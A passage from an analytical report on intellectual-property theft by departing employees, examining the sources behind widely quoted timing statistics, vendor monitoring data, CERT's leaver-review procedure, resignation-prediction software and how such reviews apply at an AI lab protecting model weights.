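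Verizon's footnote suggests that this is not a misquotation of the 26-case study, although it looks like one because the period is half as long and is measured from notice instead of departure. The footnote cites page 17 of the fourth edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide*, which Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues published in December 2012, before the study appeared. On that page, the *Common Sense Guide* tells employees to watch for colleagues "downloading large amounts of data within 30 days of resignation", but it gives no percentage.

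CERT also supplied incident data for Verizon's survey, so the 70% figure could have come from CERT, perhaps from a count that it never published. If so, it was higher than the 65% and 56% in CERT's studies of 2009 and 2011. The figure could not have come from Verizon's survey alone, which contained only three cases of insider espionage from 2012, all involving managers or executives who were trying to take proprietary information to a new employer. Misquotation is a likely but unproven explanation for the figure.

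The figure changed again that same April, when the law firm McGuireWoods seems to have combined it with the next entry in Verizon's box, which concerns saboteurs who get back in through old accounts. The firm wrote in its summary that 70% of incidents in which former employees used old accounts or "backdoors" took place within 30 days of their leaving. In June, IAPP's *How and Wow* (2013), an article from an association of privacy professionals, presented the original 70% as a finding of Verizon's survey. In 2026, Fasoo's *720% Spike*, a page from a company that sells document encryption, still repeated the claim and credited it to Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme without naming a publication.

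The 90-day version is harder to trace. Its earliest dated appearance is in Veritispottr's *What Happens to Your Data When an Employee Quits* (May 2026), a vendor's blog post that credits "Deepstrike / industry research, 2025". The likely source is DeepStrike's *Insider Threats*, a statistics page from a security testing company. The figure was not on that page in December 2026, although an earlier version may have included it. CurrentWare's undated page instead places the 90 days before the announcement.

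SC Media's *Insider threats and how to spot them* summarises a podcast in which Cappelli said that 85% of IP thieves steal within "30 to 90 days of resignation or after leaving the company". She may have been referring to the 2013 curve, which gives 84% at 90 days, but that curve covers only the days before departure.

| Source | Share | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, 2013 | About 70% | Last thefts, on a curve fitted to 26 court cases | 60 days before departure |
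| Verizon, 2013 | More than 70% | IP theft cases | 30 days from announcing resignation |
| McGuireWoods, 2013 | 70% | Incidents in which former employees used old accounts or backdoors | 30 days from leaving |
| SC Media, undated | 85% | People who steal IP | 30 to 90 days from resignation, or after leaving |
| Veritispottr, 2026 | 70% | IP theft | 90 days from announcing resignation |

These differences matter to an employer who uses the figures to decide which logs to search. The invented engineer gave notice on 1 October and left on 31 October. The 60 days in the 2013 study would run from 1 September to 30 October. An employer who had read that 70% of theft happens within 30 days of a resignation announcement might search only the 30 days before notice, all of them in September. On the 2013 curve, about 25% of last thefts would fall in September and 46% in October.

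## What monitoring software and surveys show about leavers

CERT's files cover only people who stole, but monitoring software also records employees who didn't. It can therefore show whether employees move more data out of a company before they leave than at other times. Most published figures come from the companies that sell the software. These vendors use their own customers' records and profit when employers worry about leavers.

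The best-known figures are from Cyberhaven, whose software runs on employees' computers and tracks data as people copy and send it. Coles's *How the Great Resignation Fueled the Great Employee Data Heist* summarises six months of its records from 2022, covering 1.4 million workers and 360,000 incidents of exfiltration. In the two weeks before employees gave notice, incidents ran 83.1% above the normal rate.

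The rise was smaller once employees had given notice, though press accounts disagree about which days it covers. SiliconANGLE's *Report finds insiders are a bigger data exposure risk than most executives* (2022) reports a rise of nearly 38% between notice and the last day. Security Boulevard's *Data is Being Exfiltrated by Employees* reports 37% for the last day alone, and adds that 69% of the increase before a voluntary departure came before notice. That share supports SiliconANGLE's version. If the periods before and after notice each lasted two weeks, rises of 83% and 38% would put 69% of the extra incidents before notice. If the smaller rise lasted only one day, the share would be about 97%.

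For dismissals, Coles, who is Cyberhaven's head of marketing, reports a rise of 23.1% on the day before and 109.3% on the day itself, and infers that some employees sense what is coming while others copy files quickly before they lose access. The 109.3% is the highest of these figures, but it lasted only a day. Multiplying each rise by the number of days it lasted gives a fairer comparison:

| Period | Rise over baseline | Extra incidents per person, in ordinary days' worth |
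|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before notice | 83.1% | 11.6 |
| Notice to last day, if that is two weeks | About 38% | 5.3 |
| Day before a dismissal | 23.1% | 0.2 |
| Day of a dismissal | 109.3% | 1.1 |

On these figures, someone who resigns adds about 13 times as many incidents as someone the company dismisses, mainly because people who resign have longer to prepare.

### What counts as an incident

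Cyberhaven's *The Cubicle Culprits* (2024), a later report from the same company, defines exfiltration as "transferring data outside the organization in unapproved ways". This includes deliberate theft, but also sending an email to the wrong person, copying a document to a memory stick to work on at home, or pasting company text into a free chatbot account. Generative AI tools received 13.1% of the sensitive data covered by the report.

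Lee's *9% of Employees Exfiltrated Data in the First 6 Months of 2022*, another Cyberhaven article, reports that 2.5% of employees caused at least one such incident in a given month and 9.4% did so over six months. Most of them were probably not thieves. Howard Ting, Cyberhaven's chief executive at the time, told SiliconANGLE that accidents were the leading cause. He also said that incidents fell by a factor of 10 to 20 when some customers switched on a feature that warns employees about risky transfers. The warnings may have deterred some thieves too, but so large a drop suggests that many people had not realised they were breaking a rule.

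Cyberhaven has not reported how much of the 83.1% rise was theft. Some of it could be people who plan to resign saving payslips, holiday photographs or samples of their work before they return their laptops.

### What happens before layoffs

*The Cubicle Culprits* covers 3 million workers and 831,000 incidents between November 2023 and January 2024. Its most quoted finding is that exfiltration rose 720% in the 24 hours before employees learned of a layoff, to 8.2 times the baseline. Fasoo's 2026 page has the same 720% figure in its title.

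The layoff figures come from a different sample than the 3 million workers. Cyberhaven examined "dozens of layoffs that occurred in 2023" and traced activity back more than 200 days, so much of that evidence must predate the three months in the main sample. Cyberhaven doesn't say how many people were laid off or how many incidents they caused, so readers can't tell whether the spike on the final day came from thousands of employees or from a few large transfers at a handful of firms.

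Cyberhaven found the first measurable increase in incidents 200 days before a layoff. Three weeks before, incidents were 50% above the baseline. The company says it doesn't know whether workers sensed the layoff or were already preparing to leave. Few employees could foresee a layoff 200 days away, so the early part of the rise probably has another cause. Perhaps many people at companies heading for layoffs are already looking for other jobs.

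The kinds of data changed too. In the week before a layoff, the volume leaving the company differed from the baseline as follows:

| Type of data | Change in volume |
|---|---|
| Design files and product formulas | +769% |
| Sensitive project files | +440% |
| Source code | +348% |
| Client and customer data | +8% |
| Employee personnel data | −16% |
| Payment card and similar financial data | −22% |

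This is better evidence of purpose than the total number of incidents. Careless employees should leak customer records and source code in roughly the usual proportions, whereas someone preparing for another job would favour their own designs and code. But the table measures volume, so a few people copying very large design files could account for much of the 769%.

The 2024 totals also call for caution because they don't seem to fit the hourly rates elsewhere in the report. Cyberhaven gives rates of between 8.4 and 14.9 incidents per million hours worked, depending on whether people work remotely or in an office. At those rates, three million people working about 500 hours each over the three months would cause roughly 13,000 to 22,000 incidents, a small fraction of 831,000. The hourly rates may use a narrower definition, but Cyberhaven doesn't explain the difference. Its 2022 figures are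 consistent with one another.

### A higher rate but a small share

An 83% rise shows that employees about to resign are riskier than usual, but they may still account for only a small share of a company's exfiltration, because very few employees are about to resign at any one time.

If 15% of a 10,000-person company resigns each year, 1,500 people leave. On an average day, about 58 of them, or 0.6% of the staff, are in the two weeks before they give notice. At the rate Lee gives, 0.045 incidents per employee per month, the whole company would have about 5,400 incidents a year. The leavers would normally cause 31 of these in their two weeks before notice. An 83% rise brings that to 57, or about 1% of the company's total.

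In general, if a group makes up a share q of the staff and its rate is k times everyone else's, its share of incidents is:

kq / (kq + 1 − q)

At 15% annual turnover, 0.575% of employees are in the two weeks before giving notice at any given time. If they cause incidents at 1.83 times the normal rate, they account for 1.05% of all incidents. Doubling turnover to 30% would raise that share only to about 2%. At 15% turnover, including a two-week notice period with a rate 38% above the baseline brings the share for the whole four weeks to 1.8%. For employees about to give notice to cause half of all incidents, their rate would have to be about 173 times normal.

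Layoffs also account for a small share of incidents, even though the rate rises much more. If the same company laid off 1,000 people on one day, and they caused incidents at 8.2 times the baseline rate in the 24 hours before, that would be about 12 incidents, or 0.2% of the year's total. Those 12 may matter far more than accidents such as a misaddressed spreadsheet, but an incident count doesn't measure severity.

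### How this fits with CERT's "more than half"

CERT found that over half of the insiders it studied stole something within a month of leaving, while people about to resign account for about 1% of incidents in the example. Both figures can be correct because CERT started with known, deliberate thieves and looked at when they stole, while Cyberhaven counted every unapproved transfer, most of which were not theft.

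The company of 10,000 shows how both could be true. Its leavers cause 26 more incidents in the two weeks before notice than they normally would. Suppose all 26 are deliberate thefts, and employees commit another 24 thefts over the rest of the year. Then 52% of the company's thefts would fall in the two weeks before notice, but only about 1% of its incidents would.

The theft numbers in this example are invented, and CERT's month is a different period from Cyberhaven's two weeks. The example shows only that a modest rise in all incidents could hide a strong concentration of theft. Cyberhaven's software would have recorded the same 83% rise if all 26 extra incidents were people saving personal files. Someone would have to look at what the leavers took to know which explanation is right.

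### What leavers upload to personal accounts

Netskope sells software that monitors traffic to cloud services. Its *Insider Threats Packing Their Bags With Corporate Data* (2023) examined 58,314 people who had left their jobs. It found that 15% had moved data to personal cloud accounts, such as a private Google Drive, but only 2%, or about 1,170 people, had moved files in violation of their employer's data policies.

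Netskope counted back from departure and measured the share of files, which CERT's studies had not done:

| Days before departure | Netskope: share of policy-breaking files | CERT's 2013 curve: share of last thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49% | 25% |
| 28 | 74% | 44% |
| 49 | 84% | 64% |
| 91 | 94% | 85% |

Netskope's percentages are higher than CERT's in every row, even though CERT's curve covers only last thefts, which should make its percentages higher. This suggests that copying is concentrated even closer to departure than CERT estimated. Leavers moved about 3.5% of the files per day in the last two weeks, compared with about 0.24% per day between seven and thirteen weeks before departure.

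Some of that concentration comes from how Netskope collected its data. *Insider Threats packing their bags with your data* (Estep, 2023), a conference talk by one of the researchers, gives the study period as July 2022 to April 2023. If the records began in July, they would cover at most the last six weeks of someone who left in mid-August and would miss any earlier copying. The study also covered only cloud services, so it missed memory sticks and printouts. And because it counted files, one person's bulk copying just before leaving could outweigh dozens of small thefts. In one of Estep's cases, an insider uploaded 2,700 files to a personal Google Drive 12 days before leaving.

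It is also unclear how Netskope identified the leavers. Its 207 customers had 4.7 million active users, so at 15% annual turnover almost 600,000 would have left in ten months. The study covers about a tenth of that number. If employers were more likely to record a departure when they already had concerns about the person, the 2% would be too high for leavers in general.

Estep reports that leavers made 75% of all their uploads to personal accounts, including harmless files such as cat photographs, in their last 50 days. The share for policy-breaking files was only slightly higher, with 84% uploaded in the last 49 days. People also clear out their own files near the end of a job, so the timing of an upload is weak evidence of theft. Even a policy alert can mislead, as when one person set off more than 300 by uploading their own tax records and bank statements.

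Netskope and Cyberhaven disagree about the effect of notice. Assuming a typical two-week notice period, Netskope's figures imply that employees moved about twice as many files after notice as in the two weeks before it (49% against 25%). Cyberhaven found the larger rise before notice. The two companies measured different things, and both could be right if people make many small transfers before resigning and a few very large ones at the end, but neither published enough data to check this.

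Netskope (2021) had also found a late rise in volume, with departing employees uploading three times more data than usual to personal cloud accounts in their last 30 days. These figures don't measure what share of a company's losses comes from leavers, because the researchers left out everyone who stayed. Estep acknowledges this limit and describes an insider who uploaded 1,900 files, including patents and legal documents, without leaving the company. In an interview with TechNode Global, Netskope warned employers against concentrating on particular groups of employees.

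*The 2024 Data Loss Landscape* (2024), a report by the vendor Proofpoint, says that departing employees caused 87% of "anomalous file exfiltration" among its cloud customers over nine months of 2023. It defines neither "anomalous" nor "departing". At 15% annual turnover, about 11% of staff would leave in nine months. If "departing" covers all of them, they would have to cause such incidents, on average, about 53 times as often as those who stayed. That might be possible if "anomalous" means only the largest bulk downloads. The high share might also reflect employers setting up stricter alerts for people who have resigned. Without the definitions, we cannot tell from the 87% how much exfiltration leavers are responsible for.

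### The 59% who kept something

Surveys give much higher numbers than Netskope's 2%. The most quoted is 59%, from Ponemon Institute's *Data Loss Risks During Downsizing* (2009), which the security company Symantec paid for. It opens by stating that 59% of employees who leave "are stealing company data". The survey question was the milder "Did you keep any company data or information after leaving your former employer?"

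The Ponemon Institute surveyed people online in the United States in January 2009, during a deep recession, and paid them a small sum. Of 25,067 usable replies, 4,214 came from people who had changed or lost a job in the past year. It kept only those whose employer had assigned them a computer (1,510) and whose work also required access to proprietary information (945). Of these, 553 answered yes.

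The 59% therefore applies to fewer than a quarter of the leavers who replied. The researchers did not ask the rest, many of whom had little to take. The 553 are 13% of all 4,214 leavers, so 13% is a minimum for the whole group.

Keeping information is also a broad category. Of those who said they kept some, 35% had simply not deleted files that were already on their home computer, and 16% said they had permission. The 79% who said they had no permission make up about 46% of all 945 respondents. Most of the material was fairly ordinary office data, such as email lists (kept by 65%) and customer information (39%). Only 3%, about 17 people, kept source code. Salespeople made up 24% of the sample and research and development staff 1%, so the survey provides little evidence about engineers or scientists.

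Ponemon Institute asked respondents whether they trusted their former employer. Its chart shows that 61% of those who took data had an unfavourable view of the employer, but the text misreports this as 61% of those with an unfavourable view taking data. The published counts imply that about 81% of people who distrusted their employer kept something, compared with about 24% of those who trusted it. That is a much stronger link with resentment than CERT found, although respondents gave their opinions after leaving, and 37% had left at their employer's request.

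The survey contains nothing about timing. It asked how people took the information, but not on what date or how long before notice.

The law firm Littler describes another survey with a similar result in *Recent study reveals troubling amount employee misuse and theft company data*. Half of respondents admitted leaving a job with some of their employer's confidential information, and 40% said they would use it in a new job.

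### Two different figures of 63%

The 63% figure comes from Code42, the software company behind Incydr. SecurityInfoWatch's *Code42 releases the latest edition of its Global Data Exposure Report* (2019) reproduces the announcement, which states that 63% of respondents "admit to bringing data from past employers to their new jobs". The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question.

Those respondents were 1,028 information security leaders and 615 business decision-makers in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Code42 didn't select them for having recently left a job, and "past employers" could mean any they had ever worked for. The result reflects badly on the security profession, but it cannot show what a typical employee does on leaving.

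Later accounts omit this detail. Threatpost's *Code42 Incydr Series* attributes the 63% to "employees". Fischbein's *Insider threats*, an article for the World Economic Forum by an executive at the security company Check Point, attributes it to "all employees".

Code42's *2020 Data Exposure Report* (2020), based on a survey of 4,505 office workers, found that 63% of those who had taken data to a new job admitted doing so more than once. This figure matches the 2019 result but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't show how many of the 4,505 had taken anything. The survey also suggests that new employers sometimes play a part, since 32% of those who had brought data said their new employer encouraged them to share it with colleagues.

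### Little new timing data in 2025 and 2026

Most recent reports on insider risk either repeat the older timing figures, as Fasoo's page does, or measure something else. Cyberhaven's sales document *Departing Employees Pose Significant Data Risk* (2026) adds only an anecdote about an employee who accepted another job, uploaded a résumé to job sites and copied files and emails to a memory stick over several days.

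The large surveys don't show when exfiltration happens relative to notice or departure either. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* describes Ponemon Institute's 2026 study of 354 organisations, which reports costs and an average of 67 days to contain an incident. PwC's *Insider risk* (2026) asked senior leaders how prepared they felt, and Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 725 IT and security professionals.

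The most substantial new evidence is a Google researcher's study of 1,002 malicious insider cases from American legal documents, described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Of these cases, 909 involved exfiltration, about ten times the 93 IP theft cases CERT had in 2013. However, the new collection also includes theft of other kinds of data and, like CERT's, is biased towards cases that reach court.

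The published summary divides the exfiltration cases only by whether the insider still worked at the company when taking the data. Insiders took data only during employment in 654 cases, both during and after it in 117, and only afterwards in 138. In 28% of cases, then, the insider took at least some of the data after leaving. Some still had access to company files because nobody had corrected the sharing settings.

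## How a review of a departing employee works

A leaver review is a closer examination of a departing employee's logged activity, from before they give notice until their last day. Moore and colleagues published a procedure in 2012 with seven numbered steps, from the employment contract to the exit interview. The procedure also depends on an inventory of valuable files, but Moore and colleagues don't list this as a step because they assume the inventory already exists.

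### From the contract to the exit interview

The first two steps take place at hiring, when new employees consent to monitoring and agree that the company owns the IP they will work with. These terms allow the company to read its logs later and help it defend its ownership in court. CERT's cases show that an agreement doesn't stop every thief. Applicants may also go elsewhere if a company's terms are stricter than its competitors', and staff who suspect surveillance may become less loyal. Moore and colleagues wrote for American employers and told those in other countries to check local law and custom first.

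Next, the employer needs to know which files are valuable and who can open them. The procedure assumes that "data owners", the managers who decide who may use information, have identified and labelled the valuable files, and that the personnel department keeps track of everyone with access. That is a lot to expect, because labels go out of date and the IT department, rather than personnel, usually holds the access records. Without accurate labels and access records, a reviewer can't tell a leaver's own project from somebody else's. Steve, CERT's fictional software developer, partly gave himself away by downloading components he had never worked on.

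When someone resigns, the personnel department tells the IT staff. This message can easily arrive late, for instance if a manager spends a week trying to change the employee's mind before passing on the resignation letter. For contractors it may never arrive, because they work for another firm and the client's personnel department may not know they have finished their work.

The IT staff, or a program, then review the employee's last 30 days at work. Moore and colleagues recommend looking for large downloads to a laptop or memory stick, email to competitors or personal accounts, and uploads to webmail. People who take a lot of data often move it across the internal network to their own computer first, so unusual internal traffic can be an early sign. The employee must not be able to alter the logs, and the reviewer must be someone who will report what they find. Both conditions are hard to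 meet when the employee is a system administrator whose close colleagues would do the review.

IT staff can see that someone copied 400 files, but they seldom know whether the job required it, so they report anything suspicious to the data owner. When the company confronts Steve, he insists that the downloads were part of doing his job well, and only someone who knew his assignments could judge whether that was true. This check fails if the data owner is involved in the theft. In one case in CERT's files, the head of public finance at a securities firm took his staff to a competitor, and he would have been the natural person to ask.

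The data owner and the personnel department then decide what to do, with advice from lawyers. They can block a transfer, confront the employee or prepare a lawsuit, but all of this takes time, and they have almost none if the employee leaves an hour after resigning.

The last step is the exit interview, where the company repeats that it owns the material and presents any evidence of copying. In the fictional case, Steve confirms that he understands this but doesn't mention the downloads until his employer does. The company then threatens to sue his friend Gary, who closes the rival start-up. The case ends well for the company, but Steve had already handed over much of the code, and a competitor with money for lawyers might not have given in.

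### What starts a review

Security staff can't review a departing employee until they know the employee is leaving. Microsoft's monitoring product, Purview Insider Risk Management, has a ready-made policy for data theft by departing users. The policy starts evaluating a user's activity only when the personnel system supplies a resignation or termination date, someone deletes the user's account, or an analyst adds the user by hand. Microsoft (2024) announced an update that also lets administrators have the software raise a user's risk level when a resignation date arrives.

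Formal notice is a clear trigger, and it is the same for everyone. Its weakness is that the employee chooses the date.

If the personnel department doesn't report a resignation, reviewers can look for signs of it in the employee's computer account. The email rule by Hanley and Montelibano looks for accounts that the IT department has disabled, which normally happens on the employee's last day or later. By then a review can gather evidence but can't stop the copying. They also suggested a one-line command that lists every account due to expire in the next 30 days. If the IT department sets an expiry date as soon as someone gives notice, the list identifies leavers while they are still at work. Hanley and Montelibano acknowledged that many organisations would not set expiry dates this way. The list would also include contractors on fixed terms, even if the company planned to renew their contracts.

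An employer planning a dismissal knows about it before the employee does, so it can search the logs in advance and remove access during the dismissal meeting. Keeping the plan secret is difficult, because some employees may sense what is coming. *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), from the US Interagency Security Committee, is a guide to such departures.

Microsoft also sells a policy that starts much earlier, after a poor performance review, a change in job level or a threatening message. CERT's cases offer little support for using it against IP theft, since only 11 of the 48 insiders showed signs of dissatisfaction.

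| Trigger | When the review can start | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | The day the employee resigns | A prompt message from the personnel department | The employee chooses the date and may leave at once |
| Account set to expire | Up to 30 days before the last day | Expiry dates that match departures | Includes contractors who will stay |
| Disabled or deleted account | The last day or later | Prompt account removal | Too late to stop copying |
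| Planned dismissal | Before the employee knows | Secrecy | Covers only people the company dismisses |
| Predicted resignation | Possibly weeks before notice | Wide monitoring of all staff | Many flags for people who will stay |

### Software that predicts resignations

Several vendors argue that waiting for notice to start a review is too late. Abnormal AI's *The Two Weeks Before the Resignation* (2026) places the riskiest period before notice, when the employee has full access and no leaver process has begun, but it gives no data. Gurucul calls reliance on notice the "notice period fallacy" and says exfiltration usually begins at least 30 days earlier. Cyberhaven's figures show a rise in incidents before notice, but CERT's cases don't support the claim that exfiltration usually starts that early. Only 14 of the 48 insiders were known to have started more than a month before departure, and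 that group would include anyone who started a month before notice.

The software draws on many kinds of personal information. The model that Gurucul sells to predict "flight risk" uses performance scores, the length of the employee's commute, visits to job sites, telling phrases in email subject lines and edits to any document named "resume". It also uses downloads of product designs, which suggest theft more than an impending resignation. A high score could therefore mean that someone is job-hunting or that they are copying files, and an analyst would have to find out which.

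Recruiters visit job sites all day, so the software described in Exabeam's *Workforce Protection* compares employees with others in the same role. Abnormal AI's product compares each person's activity with months of their own history. Microsoft (2022) introduced a test version of a "leavers classifier", which searches for messages in which staff explicitly say they intend to leave. According to the product notice in Handsontek's *Microsoft 365 compliance center*, the software replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default.

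In *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets*, AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of 121,883 finance professionals on a public register in Hong Kong would leave their firm in the following month. About 2.3% did. In comparisons between one person who left and one who stayed, their best model gave the leaver the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

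Even with that small advantage, most of the model's flags are wrong because so few people leave in any one month. Its average precision, the typical share of correct flags as an analyst works down the ranked list, was 0.038, compared with about 0.023 for a random list. At that rate, an employer would flag roughly 25 people who stayed for every one who left.

Most of the model's predictive power came from facts about the firm and the person's colleagues, such as how long staff typically stayed. When more than 30% of someone's colleagues had left in the previous six months, that person's chance of leaving was 23% higher than usual, which would raise the average monthly rate from 2.3% to about 2.8%. The predictions also became less accurate, with average precision falling from about 0.045 in 2010–2012 to about 0.031 in 2023–2024.

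Predictions of who will leave look more accurate for the people ranked most likely to do so. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (Liu and Ge, 2025) used the online career profiles of American IT staff to predict who would change employer in the first half of 2016. Of the 30 people its model ranked most likely to leave, 24 did, as did 64 of the top 100. But 5,831 of the 82,862 people in the test left, so the top 100 included only about 1% of those who left. The data covered 753 companies, at least 653 of which would have had nobody in the top 100.

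More intrusive data does not guarantee a better prediction. *WELD* (2025), a workplace dataset, includes emotions estimated from employees' faces. In the part used to study turnover, 14 of 27 people left. One model gave leavers a higher score than stayers 79% of the time, but a second analysis, which accounted for when people left, scored only 52%, hardly better than chance. The researchers declined to recommend facial emotion as a predictor on its own.

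An employer who can read browsing records and email might predict departures better than researchers using public career data. But none of these studies measured theft, so even an accurate forecast would only identify who will leave.

Privacy objections became public in China in February 2022. According to The China Project's *Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool that flags employees* (2022), a man wrote online that he had lost his job on his first day back after the Spring Festival. He alleged that his boss told him, "I know exactly when you started thinking about leaving!" He posted a screenshot of software that counted visits to job sites and applications sent, and said his employer, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, used it.

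The Star's *China tech firm develops controversial IT system* (2022) identified the maker as Sangfor Technologies, a listed company in Shenzhen. A Zhihu spokesperson told Pandaily that Zhihu had never installed or used the system (*Zhihu Denies Using Behavior Perception System to Monitor Employees*, 2022). Sangfor removed the product from its website after the outcry, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (*Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool that flags employees*, 2022).

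A prediction can also harm people who had no plans to leave. In an article by SHRM, an association of human resources managers, the analyst Ben Eubanks warned that managers may deny training to employees the software flags. Since chances to develop keep many people in their jobs, the prediction could help cause the resignation.

Discrimination is another danger. AlKetbi and colleagues used a language model to infer each person's gender and country of origin from their name, and these inferences contributed only 4.3% of the model's predictive power. An employer who copied the method would take on a serious legal and ethical risk for almost no gain in accuracy.

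CERT's procedure avoids much of this because it applies the same test to everyone who leaves. Moore and colleagues list this consistency and the employee's informed consent among its main benefits. Employees also choose to tell their employer that they are resigning, whereas a job search is private.

### How far back the logs must go

A review of a departing employee includes a lookback, which examines logs from before the employee gave notice. The lookback is easy to overlook because the 2012 procedure describes monitoring that starts after the personnel department reports a resignation. In the fictional case, Steve made his last big download before he resigned, so his employer could have found it only in stored logs.

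Moore and colleagues require 30 days of stored logs, which would allow a review even if someone resigned and left on the same day. But Steve's employer would need about six months of logs to trace all his downloads. Moore and colleagues note that longer storage may help with investigations and prosecutions.

The number of days of logs a company must keep depends on when it runs the search. If a reviewer wants to see the 90 days before notice but starts work only on the last day of a 30-day notice period, the logs must go back 120 days. If the company saves a copy of the logs on the day of notice, 90 days is enough. A search on the last day needs 60 days of logs to cover the 60 days before departure, which the 2013 study estimated would include about 70% of last thefts.

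Retention can differ between kinds of record. Microsoft lets Purview customers include up to 90 days of most logged activity from before the trigger, but only ten days of email. After the trigger, the policy stays active for between one and 30 days. For the invented engineer who gave notice on 1 October and left on 31 October, the longest settings would give these dates:

| Trigger | Most activity covered from | Email covered from | Policy active until |
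|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, 1 October | 3 July | 21 September | 31 October |
| Account deletion, 7 November | 9 August | 28 October | 7 December |

Suppose the engineer took a design on 20 September. A policy triggered by notice would cover that date if the engineer uploaded the design to a cloud drive, but would miss it by one day if the engineer emailed it. A policy triggered by account deletion would also miss nearly all the email from the notice period. The company's mail server might still hold those messages, but someone would have to think to search it separately.

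A long notice period can outlast the policy it triggers. If an employee gives three months' notice, the policy could stop two months before the last day unless something else restarts it.

### How data left in 2011, and how it leaves now

A lookback is useful only if the logs cover the route the data took. Hanley and colleagues counted the routes in 50 of CERT's cases in 2011:

| Route | Share of the 50 cases |
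|---|---|
| Work email | 30% (15) |
| Memory sticks, CDs and other removable media | 30% (15) |
| Remote access to the network | 28% (14) |
| Laptops | 20% (10) |
| Printed documents | 8% (4) |
| File transfer from inside the network | 6% (3) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some insiders used several routes. Seven of the 15 who used email also took data another way, most often on a laptop, so a suspicious email is a good reason to check the other logs. The figure for paper is low partly because the researchers started with 64 cases and kept only the 50 in which a computer or network would probably have recorded something.

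Insiders stole business plans almost entirely over the network, but more often took source code and finished software out on laptops and removable media. Hanley and colleagues suggest file size as a possible reason for the difference. Many of the remote sessions took place just before the insider resigned or soon after they accepted a job with a competitor. At least five of the 14 insiders connected after normal working hours.

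Some insiders disguised their transfers. One programmer at an investment bank resigned and then ran a script that compressed and merged source code files, encrypted and renamed the result, and uploaded it to an outside server. A search for the original file names would have missed that upload.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Even within the sample, insiders mostly used CDs before 2005 and memory sticks or external drives afterwards. Personal cloud storage and generative AI tools have since become important routes, as the Netskope and Cyberhaven figures showed. Those figures can't update the 2011 shares of thefts, because Netskope's 15% is a share of leavers and Cyberhaven's 13.1% is a share of sensitive data that includes accidents.

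Monitoring products have adapted to these changes. Microsoft's departing-user policy can check for printing, downloads, and transfers to services such as Dropbox and Google Drive. A separate policy checks for sensitive information in employees' prompts to AI tools and in the replies. It depends on a browser extension, so it would not cover a conversation on an employee's private phone.

AI tools make intent harder to judge. An engineer who pastes 500 lines of source code into a chatbot may want help with a bug. But if the engineer used a personal account, the conversation may remain available to them after they leave, giving them a private copy of the code whatever their original purpose was.

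### What CERT's sample rule would catch

The email rule by Hanley and Montelibano is a small example of an automated leaver review. It sends an alert when a message meets four conditions:

- The sender is a departing employee.
- The sender sent it in the last 30 days.
- The recipient's address is outside the organisation.
- The sender's email for that day exceeds a set size, with 50,000 bytes as a starting point.

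A security analyst then receives a table listing each matching message's sender, recipient, subject line and size, and the network address of the computer that sent it.

The rule would easily catch an engineer who emailed a two-megabyte design to a private account a week before leaving. It would miss the same design if the engineer copied it to a memory stick, uploaded it to webmail or printed it. In the 50-case study, 35 insiders did not use work email at all, so no adjustment to this rule would have caught them.

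Hanley and Montelibano call the 50,000-byte threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest starting between 20,000 and 50,000. Mail systems typically encode attachments in a way that makes them about a third larger, so a file of roughly 37,000 bytes reaches 50,000 when sent. A short PDF or a photograph is often bigger than that, so the rule would flag an honest departing employee who sends a contract to a supplier, a handover file to a client, or a payslip to a personal address.

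Leavers alone can trigger many alerts. An honest employee who sends three such emails on each of 22 working days would trigger 66. The company of 10,000 from the earlier example has about 125 leavers a month, and if they all did this, together they would trigger 8,250 alerts.

The analyst can shorten the list by searching only for messages to competitors, personal accounts or particular countries. That would remove most of the email to suppliers and clients, but it would also miss any files a thief sent to an accomplice at an address the search doesn't cover.

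The researchers' sample code also doesn't match their description of the rule. The rule as described totals the size of everything a person sends in a day, but the code only checks the size field in each log entry. If each entry records one message, someone could send 40 emails of 40,000 bytes in a day, or 1.6 million bytes in total, without an alert. An employer who copied the code would need to add a step that calculates each person's daily total.

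### The same review at an AI lab

An AI lab can follow the same steps but has to search different records. Its most valuable files include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. During training, the lab regularly saves the weights in files called checkpoints. The lab also has to protect its code, experimental results and the settings it used to train each model.

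| Record | What it can show | Possible sign of theft | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | Who downloaded or changed which code | Downloads from projects outside the person's work | A new laptop, or help for another team |
| Checkpoint storage | Who read or copied weights, and where to | A copy to an account the lab does not control | Moving a model to a partner's computers for testing |
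| Training-job logs | Who ran which job, with what code, data and settings | A job that sends files to an unknown outside address | A job that fetches or saves data at an approved outside service |
| Shared documents | Who opened, downloaded or shared a document | Sharing a folder with a private address | Preparing a handover |
| Chat | Who sent files or exported conversations | Exporting a whole research channel | Finding the reasons for an old decision |

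CERT's 50,000-byte threshold would be a poor guide at an AI lab. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, four million times the threshold. A copy of that size going to a laptop should stand out, but training and testing jobs move files this large within the lab's data centres all the time, so the destination is a better sign of theft than the size. CERT's rule would also miss the settings file for a training run, which may be only a few thousand bytes long but could be among the most useful things for a competitor to have.

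A review of repository logs can miss the theft of code because engineers normally keep a working copy on their computers. In Git, the most widely used version control system, that copy usually includes the project's past versions. An engineer who wants to take the code may not need to download anything in the final month, so the log would show only routine updates. The lab would need monitoring software on the laptop to detect someone copying the code to an external drive.

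If a coding agent, an AI program that carries out software tasks for an employee, works through the employee's own account, the log may attribute hundreds of the agent's file requests to the employee. A sudden rise above the employee's baseline could then mean theft or just a new tool. Giving each agent its own identity would let a reviewer distinguish its requests from the employee's.

The lab also needs to consider who should act as the data owner. For a particular model, this might be the research lead, who can say whether a colleague had a reason to open another team's checkpoints. If the research lead is the one leaving, the lab needs someone else with enough technical knowledge to judge. There may be few such people, and several of them may be planning to join the same start-up.

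### Removing access and collecting devices

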